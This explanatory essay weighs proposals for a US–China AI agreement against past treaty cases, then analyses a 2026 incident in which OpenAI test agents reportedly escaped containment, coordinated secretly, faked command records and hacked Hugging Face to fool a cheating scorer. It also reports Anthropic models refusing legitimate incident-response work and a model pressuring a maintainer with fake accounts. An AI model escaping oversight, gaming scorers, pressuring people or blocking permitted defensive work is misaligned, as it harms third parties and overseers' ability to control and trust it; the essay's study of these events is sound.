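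Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter, thinks better inspections would not solve the harder problem of finding a bargain both sides would accept. He argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the shared interest Plan A relies on is not enough to produce one. Washington and Beijing may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the research and who sets the thresholds. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive to Beijing and hard for Washington to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment.

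Verification cannot produce a deal if the two sides' minimum terms conflict. Suppose Washington will sign only if it keeps a lead of at least six months, while Beijing will sign only if it ends up no more than three months behind. No deal satisfies both, even with perfect inspections. If both governments came to fear an AI disaster more, Washington might settle for a two-month lead and Beijing might tolerate four. Any lead between two and four months would then satisfy both. Evidence of danger could therefore make a deal possible, but only if it changed what the governments were willing to give up. Concessions elsewhere, such as relief from export controls, might also make a deal possible.

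Friedman doubts that alarm about AI would be enough to bring China into an agreement, because its leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI in an international scheme that exposes their research. Plan A predicts that Beijing will change its mind as American AI pulls ahead. Friedman replies that this mistakes a disagreement for a lack of information.

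Friedman names no observation that would change his mind, but he does describe an agreement he would find credible. It would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, let each side reverse its concessions, send disputes to a third party, and rest on domestic laws that could outlast a change of leader. Supporters could adopt most of these terms by redrafting the agreement, without new evidence. Friedman also notes that the Plan A team's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

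The blogger 1a3orn made a related complaint about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The plan describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before doing so. In one scene, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree. 1a3orn argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. A government can detect incoming missiles with radar, but it would have to rely on a panel of quarrelling experts to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous.

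One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. This author thought openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than having neither. That defends the plan as better than nothing, but it does not explain why a government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without agreed rules.

1a3orn also doubted that China would feel any need for a deal. America's lead in AI models was perhaps eight months, while China led in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The same author conceded that if China caught up, or did not see a gap of a few months as fatal, the argument that Beijing would want a deal would be significantly weaker. But the United States would then want a deal more, because the side that is falling behind has more to gain from stopping, a point 1a3orn accepted.

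Both sides in that exchange consider the size of the American lead relevant, and they rarely agree on a measurement in this debate. But a shrinking lead would make one government more interested in a deal and the other less interested, so the gap alone cannot show whether an agreement is becoming more likely.

### Objections that evidence cannot settle

1a3orn's third objection was to surveillance. Plan A would let governments physically monitor nearly all AI computing. It would cap computing that comes with a firm promise that nobody stored users' data at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and computing without that promise at 100 billion, a million times more. If most work and politics come to depend on AI, a government with that access could watch almost everything.

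Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, raised the same fear in a critique of Plan A. He argued that states have made past horrors possible more often than businesses have, and that the plan would give the state the tools of repression. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government can already see into data centres, take control of a company under emergency law and block a model with export controls. It said the plan would spread power by putting more companies and countries at the frontier and letting the public see how developers train AI.

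Some of this dispute is factual. Lawyers can establish what powers a president already has, and engineers can test whether monitoring equipment can protect private conversations. Changing the proposal could also help. The author who replied to 1a3orn said Plan A would still work reasonably well if it allowed far more private computing and dropped its ban on new open-weight models.

But someone who thinks no government should ever have such access objects on principle. Proof that China would comply would not answer that objection. Nor would proof that the danger is real, though the danger might persuade them to accept the access while still considering it a loss. In a discussion of the reply to Krier, one of the plan's authors admitted that it involves governments more deeply in AI and called this a "genuine downside" for anyone who expects that to go badly.

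Evidence alone could not fully resolve McBride and Thierer's worry about free speech. They argue that limits on what AI can do might also limit what people can say and learn, and that other countries should not press Americans to surrender constitutional protections. A treaty could exempt speech, but no experiment can show how much liberty people should give up for safety.

The same author thought nearly all of Krier's objections came from not believing in AI far more capable than people. A commenter who believes in such AI but still opposes Plan A disagreed. Krier had written that his doubt was about whether such AI must arrive as a single entity with drives of its own. He accepts precautions against a few dangers, such as biological weapons, but names no evidence that would lead him to support a general slowdown.

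### Companies and officials who might accept limits

A company's leaders can want a general slowdown and keep racing without contradicting themselves, because stopping alone would mainly help their rivals. Anthropic has said it "would likely be a good thing" if the world could effectively slow AI development to gain time. The MTS Live newsletter quoted this statement and added that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said something similar.

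In these remarks, the speakers state a preference but don't specify who else would have to slow down, for how long, or how anyone would check. They also risk little by stating it while nobody is offering such a deal.

OpenAI has stated a more definite condition, in a passage that Narayanan quoted in September 2026. The company said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Going ahead would depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Those are close to the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, but in this passage OpenAI does not propose a ban in the meantime. It also does not say who would judge whether the conditions have been met, or mention what rivals do.

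David Krueger, the keynote speaker at recent protests for an AI pause, has proposed a sequence that would test such statements. First, company leaders would agree to pause if the others did. Then the United States and China would make the same promise, and an international pause would follow.

A conditional promise protects a company from stopping alone, but it is fragile. Suppose five companies each promise to pause if all five do, and each is 90% likely to keep its word. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five pause is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Observers would learn the most about the companies when the last one signed, because each would then have to pause or explain why it had not.

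Officials have said less that observers can test. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told other leaders at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence", his name for AI, "wins". A leader who believes that has a reason to refuse mutual limits as long as he expects to come first. In that remark, Trump named no condition under which he would accept them.

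## Accidents and discoveries that moved states toward treaties or away from them

Few of the leaders who would have to sign an AI agreement have said what would persuade them. But governments have faced alarming accidents and disputed science before, and negotiators and historians have recorded what officials knew when they signed or rejected treaties. Many supporters of AI limits hope for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. Past cases give some idea of what such an event can achieve and what kind of treaty follows.

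### Three reactor accidents

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and scattered radioactive material as far as Scandinavia and Germany. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. Soviet officials had kept quiet about the accident and admitted it only under Swedish pressure. They did not disclose its full extent until 25 August.

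A month after that, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main international body for nuclear cooperation, met in special session on 24–26 September and adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and another on helping after one. The first, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect as early as 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties today.

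The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, experts from both Cold War blocs already worked together there, and the staff knew how to draft treaties. Starting from nothing takes much longer. Campaigners and supportive governments took 14 months to produce the treaty banning landmines, even with a procedure designed to be fast.

The subject was also easy to agree on. Chernobyl had exposed an obvious gap in the law, since nothing had obliged the Soviet Union to warn Sweden. The notification convention filled that gap, required little of governments, and closed no reactors. Among possible AI agreements, it resembles an incident hotline far more than a cap on training.

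In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but no treaty followed. The accident released very little radiation, though about 140,000 people left their homes. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and many governments reviewed their own emergency plans. The faults were in American regulation, which the United States could fix alone. The American nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Nuclear operators around the world copied it after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, so Three Mile Island did eventually shape international practice.

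The severity of an accident appears to be a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. As after Chernobyl, the IAEA was in place and nobody doubted where the radiation came from. One likely reason for the different outcome is that the notification treaty already existed, so Fukushima exposed no gap as obvious or as easy to fill as the one Chernobyl had.

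### Ozone: limits before proof

The ozone case is more encouraging for supporters of binding limits, because governments restricted a valuable industry before they had proof of harm.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, which shield the ground from that light.

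Governments signed a first agreement on ozone in Vienna in 1985, but it covered only research and monitoring and set no controls on ozone-depleting chemicals (IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*). That May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. Formal talks on controls began in December 1986. Nine months later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve production and use of the chemicals by 1999 (Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*).

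In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the scientist Daniel Albritton, describing the advice given at Montreal, explained that nobody offered the Antarctic ozone "hole" as a reason for the Montreal Protocol, because scientists did not yet agree on its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that most scientists had considered it an anomaly. His *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) added that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The few readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had even gone down.

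At Montreal, scientists disagreed about the newer data. Some trusted satellite and ground measurements that showed ozone falling at high altitude. Others replied that dust from a 1982 volcanic eruption could distort the ground readings, that satellite sensors drift, and that six or seven years were too few to establish a trend.

Negotiators relied instead on the theory and its forecasts. Models predicted that if CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in under 75 years. If emissions were frozen, the average loss would be 2% or less, but it could still reach 7% at the latitude of Oslo. Governments had a reason not to wait for proof. CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so a modest cut at once would do more good in the long run than a drastic cut later.

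The Montreal Protocol first froze consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, then cut it in steps. To take account of new evidence, it also scheduled a scientific review for 1989 and a meeting of governments a year later. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel established that CFCs had depleted ozone over the populated northern hemisphere and caused the Antarctic hole. This proof came too late to explain why governments signed, but it helped to tighten the treaty. Governments then expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90 and moved from cuts to a complete phase-out.

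The ozone hole may still have mattered politically. IISD credits its discovery with spurring governments on, and a minister could easily have found it alarming even though scientists would not confirm its cause. If so, it was a warning shot that drew attention before it served as evidence.

Costs were changing at the same time. In 1980 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, patented a way to make the leading substitute, and it later dropped its opposition to controls. Dialogue Earth argues that substitutes made the case for action depend less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefit. At the time, though, European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. European companies were close enough to the talks that Benedick's team found an official negotiating instruction on a French chemical firm's letterhead.

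The American government was also divided. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped sway the cabinet and that Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the negotiations. The administration was known for disliking regulation, but it ended up pressing for a strong treaty. It had reason to believe that the danger was plausible and that addressing it was affordable.

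Benedick also drew a warning from the ozone hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled with no visible effect before ozone suddenly collapsed. Satellites had recorded the collapse, but their operators had programmed the computers to discard readings that far from the models' predictions. Decades without observed harm were weak evidence of safety, because the record would have looked much the same whether or not chlorine was nearing a threshold.

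The Montreal Protocol's review system is the part most relevant to AI proposals that would keep a ban in place until scientists agree. The protocol assigned named expert panels to report on a schedule and set up a meeting where governments could act on the reports.

### Evidence that a ban could not be checked

The scientific dispute in the nuclear test ban talks was about how to detect cheating. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. President Eisenhower would not negotiate until scientists had worked out how to detect violations. Tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect, but an underground test could be kept from releasing radioactive debris. Monitors could then detect it only by its seismic waves, which are similar to those from earthquakes.

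Experts from East and West met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test.

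More tests in Nevada that October upset the agreement. In January 1959, American negotiators told Soviet negotiators that the network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, theorized that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would barely disturb the surrounding rock, and that its seismic signal might shrink by a factor of 300. If so, a state could hide an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. An American panel thought a factor of 10 was more realistic.

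The two sides met again in late 1959 to examine the data. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth studied the transcripts, and Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans used all their readings. The Soviets excluded those from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Each delegation then fitted its own line to relate seismic magnitude *M* to explosive yield *Y* in kilotons:

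American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kilotons, the formulas give almost the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. At 1 kiloton, they give 3.65 and 4.2, and there are far more earthquakes at the lower magnitude. The Americans calculated that inspectors would have to distinguish a 1-kiloton test from 25,000 similar earthquakes a year worldwide, while the Soviets put the number at 3,000. The disagreement was largest for small tests, which a cheating government could hide most easily.

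Barth found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the data were uncertain enough to allow both readings. The American Hans Bethe's testimony deserved extra weight, however, because it was less likely to be shaped by his own preference. He strongly supported a test ban, yet he defended the theory of muffled explosions alongside Latter, who opposed one.

Eisenhower responded to the new evidence in April 1959 by proposing to ban only tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean. Khrushchev refused. For four years, the two governments haggled over the number of inspections on Soviet soil. The Americans lowered their demand from 20 a year to between 8 and 10, but the Soviets would allow no more than two or three. In July 1963, the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in ten days to ban all others, without inspections.

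Some of the evidence that weakened American confidence was badly wrong. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that about zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton explosion. Muffling an explosion was also difficult in practice. One American project budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, but by 1965 the engineers had spent more than that without starting to build it. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that newer seismographs had made muffled tests even easier to detect.

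Richards and Zavales say that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, even though nobody ever built the Geneva network. By then the opportunity had passed. The United States and five other countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout but did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons, because it left out underground testing, which the superpowers were content to use.

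Better seismology might not have been enough to save the wider ban. By 1962, new research had cut the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests by more than half, yet the governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, though their positions were only a few apart. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. American military chiefs supported even the partial treaty only if underground testing continued on a large scale. Doubts about detection gave opponents a strong argument, but some of them wanted to keep testing regardless of how well instruments could detect violations.

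### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal way to check compliance. Discoveries about secret Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded governments to start negotiating one in 1995. According to NTI, the resulting draft combined mandatory declarations of relevant facilities, routine visits to them, and short-notice investigations when a state suspected a violation.

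The United States rejected the Biological Weapons Protocol on 25 July 2001. In a statement printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that inspectors can list and visit every factory that makes ingredients for chemical weapons, because there are a limited number and they are recognisable. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could make a biological weapon, he said, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Any list of laboratories to inspect would be close to a random sample, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of that list.

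Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country declares a tenth of its relevant laboratories and inspectors visit a tenth of those each year. A randomly chosen relevant laboratory then has a 1% chance of a visit each year. A hidden laboratory would have a lower chance, because the government would not declare it.

Mahley also argued that visits would endanger trade secrets and defence research, and companies shared this fear. According to a 1999 bill in Congress, described by Woollett (2016) in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a single strain of bacteria could represent much of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions.

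Trial inspections could have tested both claims. According to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), by the Washington research group CSIS, a 1999 US statute called for a thorough experimental assessment of on-site inspections, but the executive branch had still not carried it out five years later. CSIS brought together 14 industry scientists and managers who doubted that the ban was unverifiable. They designed a five-day trial in which inspectors would tour a plant, check its collection of strains, compare documents and interview staff, while the company blacked out unrelated secrets. They did not yet have any results.

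Some supporters of inspections thought the protocol was premature. In the Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol*, 35 experts wanted field tests first, because a system that did not work might weaken the ban. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, disagreed in testimony published by International Information Programs (2001). He thought the draft was imperfect but believed the country would be safer with it.

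The American rejection ended the talks, but people who followed them disagree about whether it was decisive. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called it a huge mistake and noted that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the text as the basis for a decision. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, replied that the talks would have failed anyway. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had some reason to say this, but he cites the other governments' own papers. Russia wanted legal thresholds below which inspectors would presume a stock of germs was not meant for weapons. China, Iran, Pakistan and others wanted an end to Western export controls. In May 2001, several of these states formally rejected the chairman's compromise as a basis for agreement.

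Both accounts can be largely true. The talks required consensus, so a government could accept a text as the basis for a decision and still block agreement until its demands were met. Better inspections would have answered Mahley's argument about detection without affecting the dispute over exports.

The two verification cases differ in how much research followed the bad news. After 1959, the United States increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold, and within about a decade the research had resolved most of the doubts. After 2001, nobody made a comparable effort on biological inspections, and Dando and Whitby (2025) were still examining Mahley's reasons more than two decades later. An untested claim that cheating is undetectable can last indefinitely, which is a reason to fund tests of AI verification before anyone needs the results.

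### Policy windows and the five conditions

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of why some crises change policy. He described three "streams" that run separately most of the time: people become worried about a problem, experts develop solutions, and the political mood shifts for unrelated reasons. When all three come together, they create a brief opportunity to change policy, which Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody must be ready to push a proposal during that time, and he called such people policy entrepreneurs.

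The 1963 test ban fits Kingdon's model well. Fallout was the problem, and a solution had been available since August 1962, when the Western powers submitted a draft of the partial treaty. The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened the American and Soviet governments into wanting an agreement, and the text they accepted in Moscow was based on that draft. The model also helps explain why crisis treaties are narrow. Negotiators in a hurry take whatever proposal is ready, and the one ready in 1963 left out underground tests.

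Kingdon was explaining policy within one country. A treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at once, which is a much stricter requirement. In 2001, some 50 governments were ready to act on biological weapons inspections, but the United States was not.

A study of past warning shots, written with AI in mind, proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and solutions ready to use. The study also considered COVID-19, which met only some of these conditions. The World Health Organization existed and the harm was global, but governments quarrelled over where the virus came from. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and without any means of enforcement.

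The table gives a rough judgement of how each case meets the conditions.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two narrow treaties |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Disputed | Forecast | Yes, late | Partly | Binding limits |
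| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Test ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes, for fallout | Yes | Yes, late | Yes, for part | Partial ban |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Disputed | No treaty |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty |

Chernobyl is the only case that clearly meets all five conditions, but the treaties that followed it required the least, while the ozone treaty required far more despite meeting fewer conditions. A clear cause and visible harm therefore can't be necessary for binding limits, at least when governments trust the scientific theory and industry can see a way to adapt.

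An existing institution probably helps negotiators move quickly, but its presence does not predict whether they succeed. The IAEA existed during all three reactor accidents, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 in those cases. The absence of an institution might still be a sign that success is less likely.

Aligned interests fit the results best, but partly because observers see that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 and conclude that their interests had aligned. To predict treaties from aligned interests, someone would have to measure the alignment beforehand, for example by recording which concessions each government had already offered. Anyone who had done so in early 1963 would have seen the two governments moving closer on inspections without reaching agreement, and could reasonably have predicted no treaty at all.

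### Why seven cases cannot settle much

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Seven cases can show at most seven of those combinations, so nobody can tell from this table which conditions matter most or whether one can make up for another. The study also drew its conditions from some of the same cases that seem to confirm them. The test ban and the biological protocol were not among its main cases, which makes them a slightly fairer test, but they are well known because their outcomes were dramatic.

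There are few cases even for one kind of event. One of the three reactor accidents led to treaties. If the three were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate at which such accidents lead to treaties would run from about 1% to 91%. They are not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The cases also cannot show how much a warning shot raises the chance of a treaty, and more disasters would not fix this. A researcher would have to compare years that had a warning shot with years that did not. Governments signed treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any great disaster in either place, but nobody has counted the many quiet years in which governments could have signed a treaty and did not.

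## How opposing sides read the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts over a million AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to do this. Two long reports on the breach came out in late August. Supporters and opponents of limits on AI have had this same evidence for months but still disagree about what it means.

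### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own tools, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Most of the trouble came from an internal prototype OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributed only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

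Containment failed at a shared internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other there, and they used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. The technical report by OpenAI gives this order of events:

- **May:** An agent with a spreadsheet task that it could not finish offline tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. Other agents began leaving notes there, and some got online. An internal team noticed some of this.
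- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After the service crashed, OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. The company took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.
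- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19–21 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public the day after that.

Hugging Face had already gone public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

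The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some internal data. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. It counted about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

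### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models. Over six days, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

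Wijk and colleagues give a stranger account of the motive than OpenAI's report, which describes agents trying to find the solutions online. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate a correct answer to any task. But the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Hundreds of them set out to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

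Some agents volunteered to risk failing their own tasks so the others could learn something. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove confidential material from their text. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the breach, to read most of the transcripts. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, critics pointed to a case where the AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. These limits make the investigators more likely to have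 missed bad behaviour than to have invented it, so their alarming findings deserve more trust than their reassuring finding about deceiving people.

### Evidence of misaligned goals

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, and was alarmed by how many agents cooperated, how long their projects lasted and how much effort went into hiding the cheating. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep an unauthorised operation running secretly inside an AI company.

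Her "50%" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. But she listed her earlier mistakes in detail, which makes it easier to see why she changed her mind. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI went further and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts argued OpenAI's models had reached the level of cyberattack ability that the company's own safety framework calls "critical." They could be right even if the models have no lasting goals of their own, because a human attacker could use the same skills.

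### Behaviour produced by an artificial test

A commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compared tests that put AI models in situations that bring out the worst in them to locking a drinker in "an inescapable liquor store" and then announcing that he is a violent drunk. On this view, the same models behave well in ordinary use and do not seek out such situations.

OpenAI's data give this reading some support. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, many of them probably impossible. These make up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI calls the breach "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". The company later found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the models had ChatGPT's software and instructions.

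A 100-fold drop in the rate of break-in attempts may still leave a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. If a company's agents took on a million equally frustrating tasks, they would still try to break in 1,000 times.

The test also cannot explain every incident. The agent that tried to get out in May was filling in a spreadsheet. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the service. Both facts suggest that the behaviour was not confined to one model or to hacking tests, though neither proves that the models want power.

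The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warned against treating the breach as evidence that alignment training fails, because he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no such training. He was unsure whether the training would have prevented the breach.

### An ordinary security failure

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks both the admirers and the alarmists are flattering OpenAI. The models "escaped because someone left the door open," she wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). She quoted Dan Guido, who runs a security firm, calling the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In her view, OpenAI's apology also advertised how capable its models are. She wants Congress to require incident reports, outside audits of test environments and liability for harm to other companies.

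She published this on 29 July, four weeks before the two long reports. OpenAI's timeline has since strengthened her case by showing that staff saw warning signs in May, decided against stopping the test in June and restarted it in July two days after finding a serious compromise. But the investigators' findings weaken her claim that the evidence shows only ordinary firms cutting corners. Cutting corners explains how the agents could leave, but not why more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack when they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds.

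### A reason to give defenders wider access

Hugging Face's staff first asked Anthropic's models for help responding to the attack. According to Forlini, those models "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated it as hacking. The staff then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million to build defences with the best open and closed models.

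In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander objected to accounts that made the Chinese model the hero. He wrote that it helped the staff work out what had happened after the attack had succeeded, but did not stop the attack. He also pointed out that Hugging Face benefits when open-weight models become more popular.

The refusals are still a problem for defenders, and a reason to let vetted security teams use models with fewer safeguards. A government could allow this while also capping the training of stronger models. The refusals are a much weaker reason to publish models with fewer safeguards, because attackers could download them too.

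### Findings that would separate the readings

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Answers to these questions would be more useful than further detail about the attack. METR wants outsiders to investigate motives and their origins after every serious incident, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.

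OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had increased as they went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original instead, and was rewarded for it. This suggests a learned habit of getting a good score by any available means, which is more serious than a quirk of one test but much less serious than a plan to take power.

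Researchers could learn more by changing one condition at a time:

- They could give similar agents only tasks with honest solutions and leave a way out of the test environment. If break-outs nearly disappeared, the impossible tasks were probably the main cause.
- They could give agents office work, normal safeguards and explicit permission to give up. Break-outs under those conditions would count heavily against the artificial-test reading.
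- They could watch what agents do once there is nothing left to gain. An agent that kept hidden access after its task had ended would be strong evidence of lasting goals.
- They could repeat the tests in well-built environments at several companies. If only careless companies had escapes, Klonick's reading would gain.
- They could run mock attacks in which some defenders have restricted models and others do not, which would show how much time the safeguards cost them.

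OpenAI has shut down and encrypted the prototype, and the investigators could not question it, so for now others can only approximate the original conditions.

Incidents elsewhere already make it harder to blame OpenAI alone. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* mentions a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. By 6 August, Representative Ted Lieu was telling an interviewer that advanced models had also hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But some attacks in the news are evidence about misuse. Hackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, and those agents were doing what the hackers wanted. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI, so it should not count as evidence for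 any of these readings.

### How two reasonable readers can move apart

The economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible responses to the breach in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). It came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which was a reason to worry more. But the Chinese model seemed to have handled the defence well, and apparently nobody was harmed, which were reasons to worry less. He thought the net effect was unclear and that few people were considering the reasons to worry less.

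Alexander answered that the first rain from a hurricane is often light, so once people know the hurricane is real, they should judge its strength by what they know about hurricanes rather than by the first few drops.

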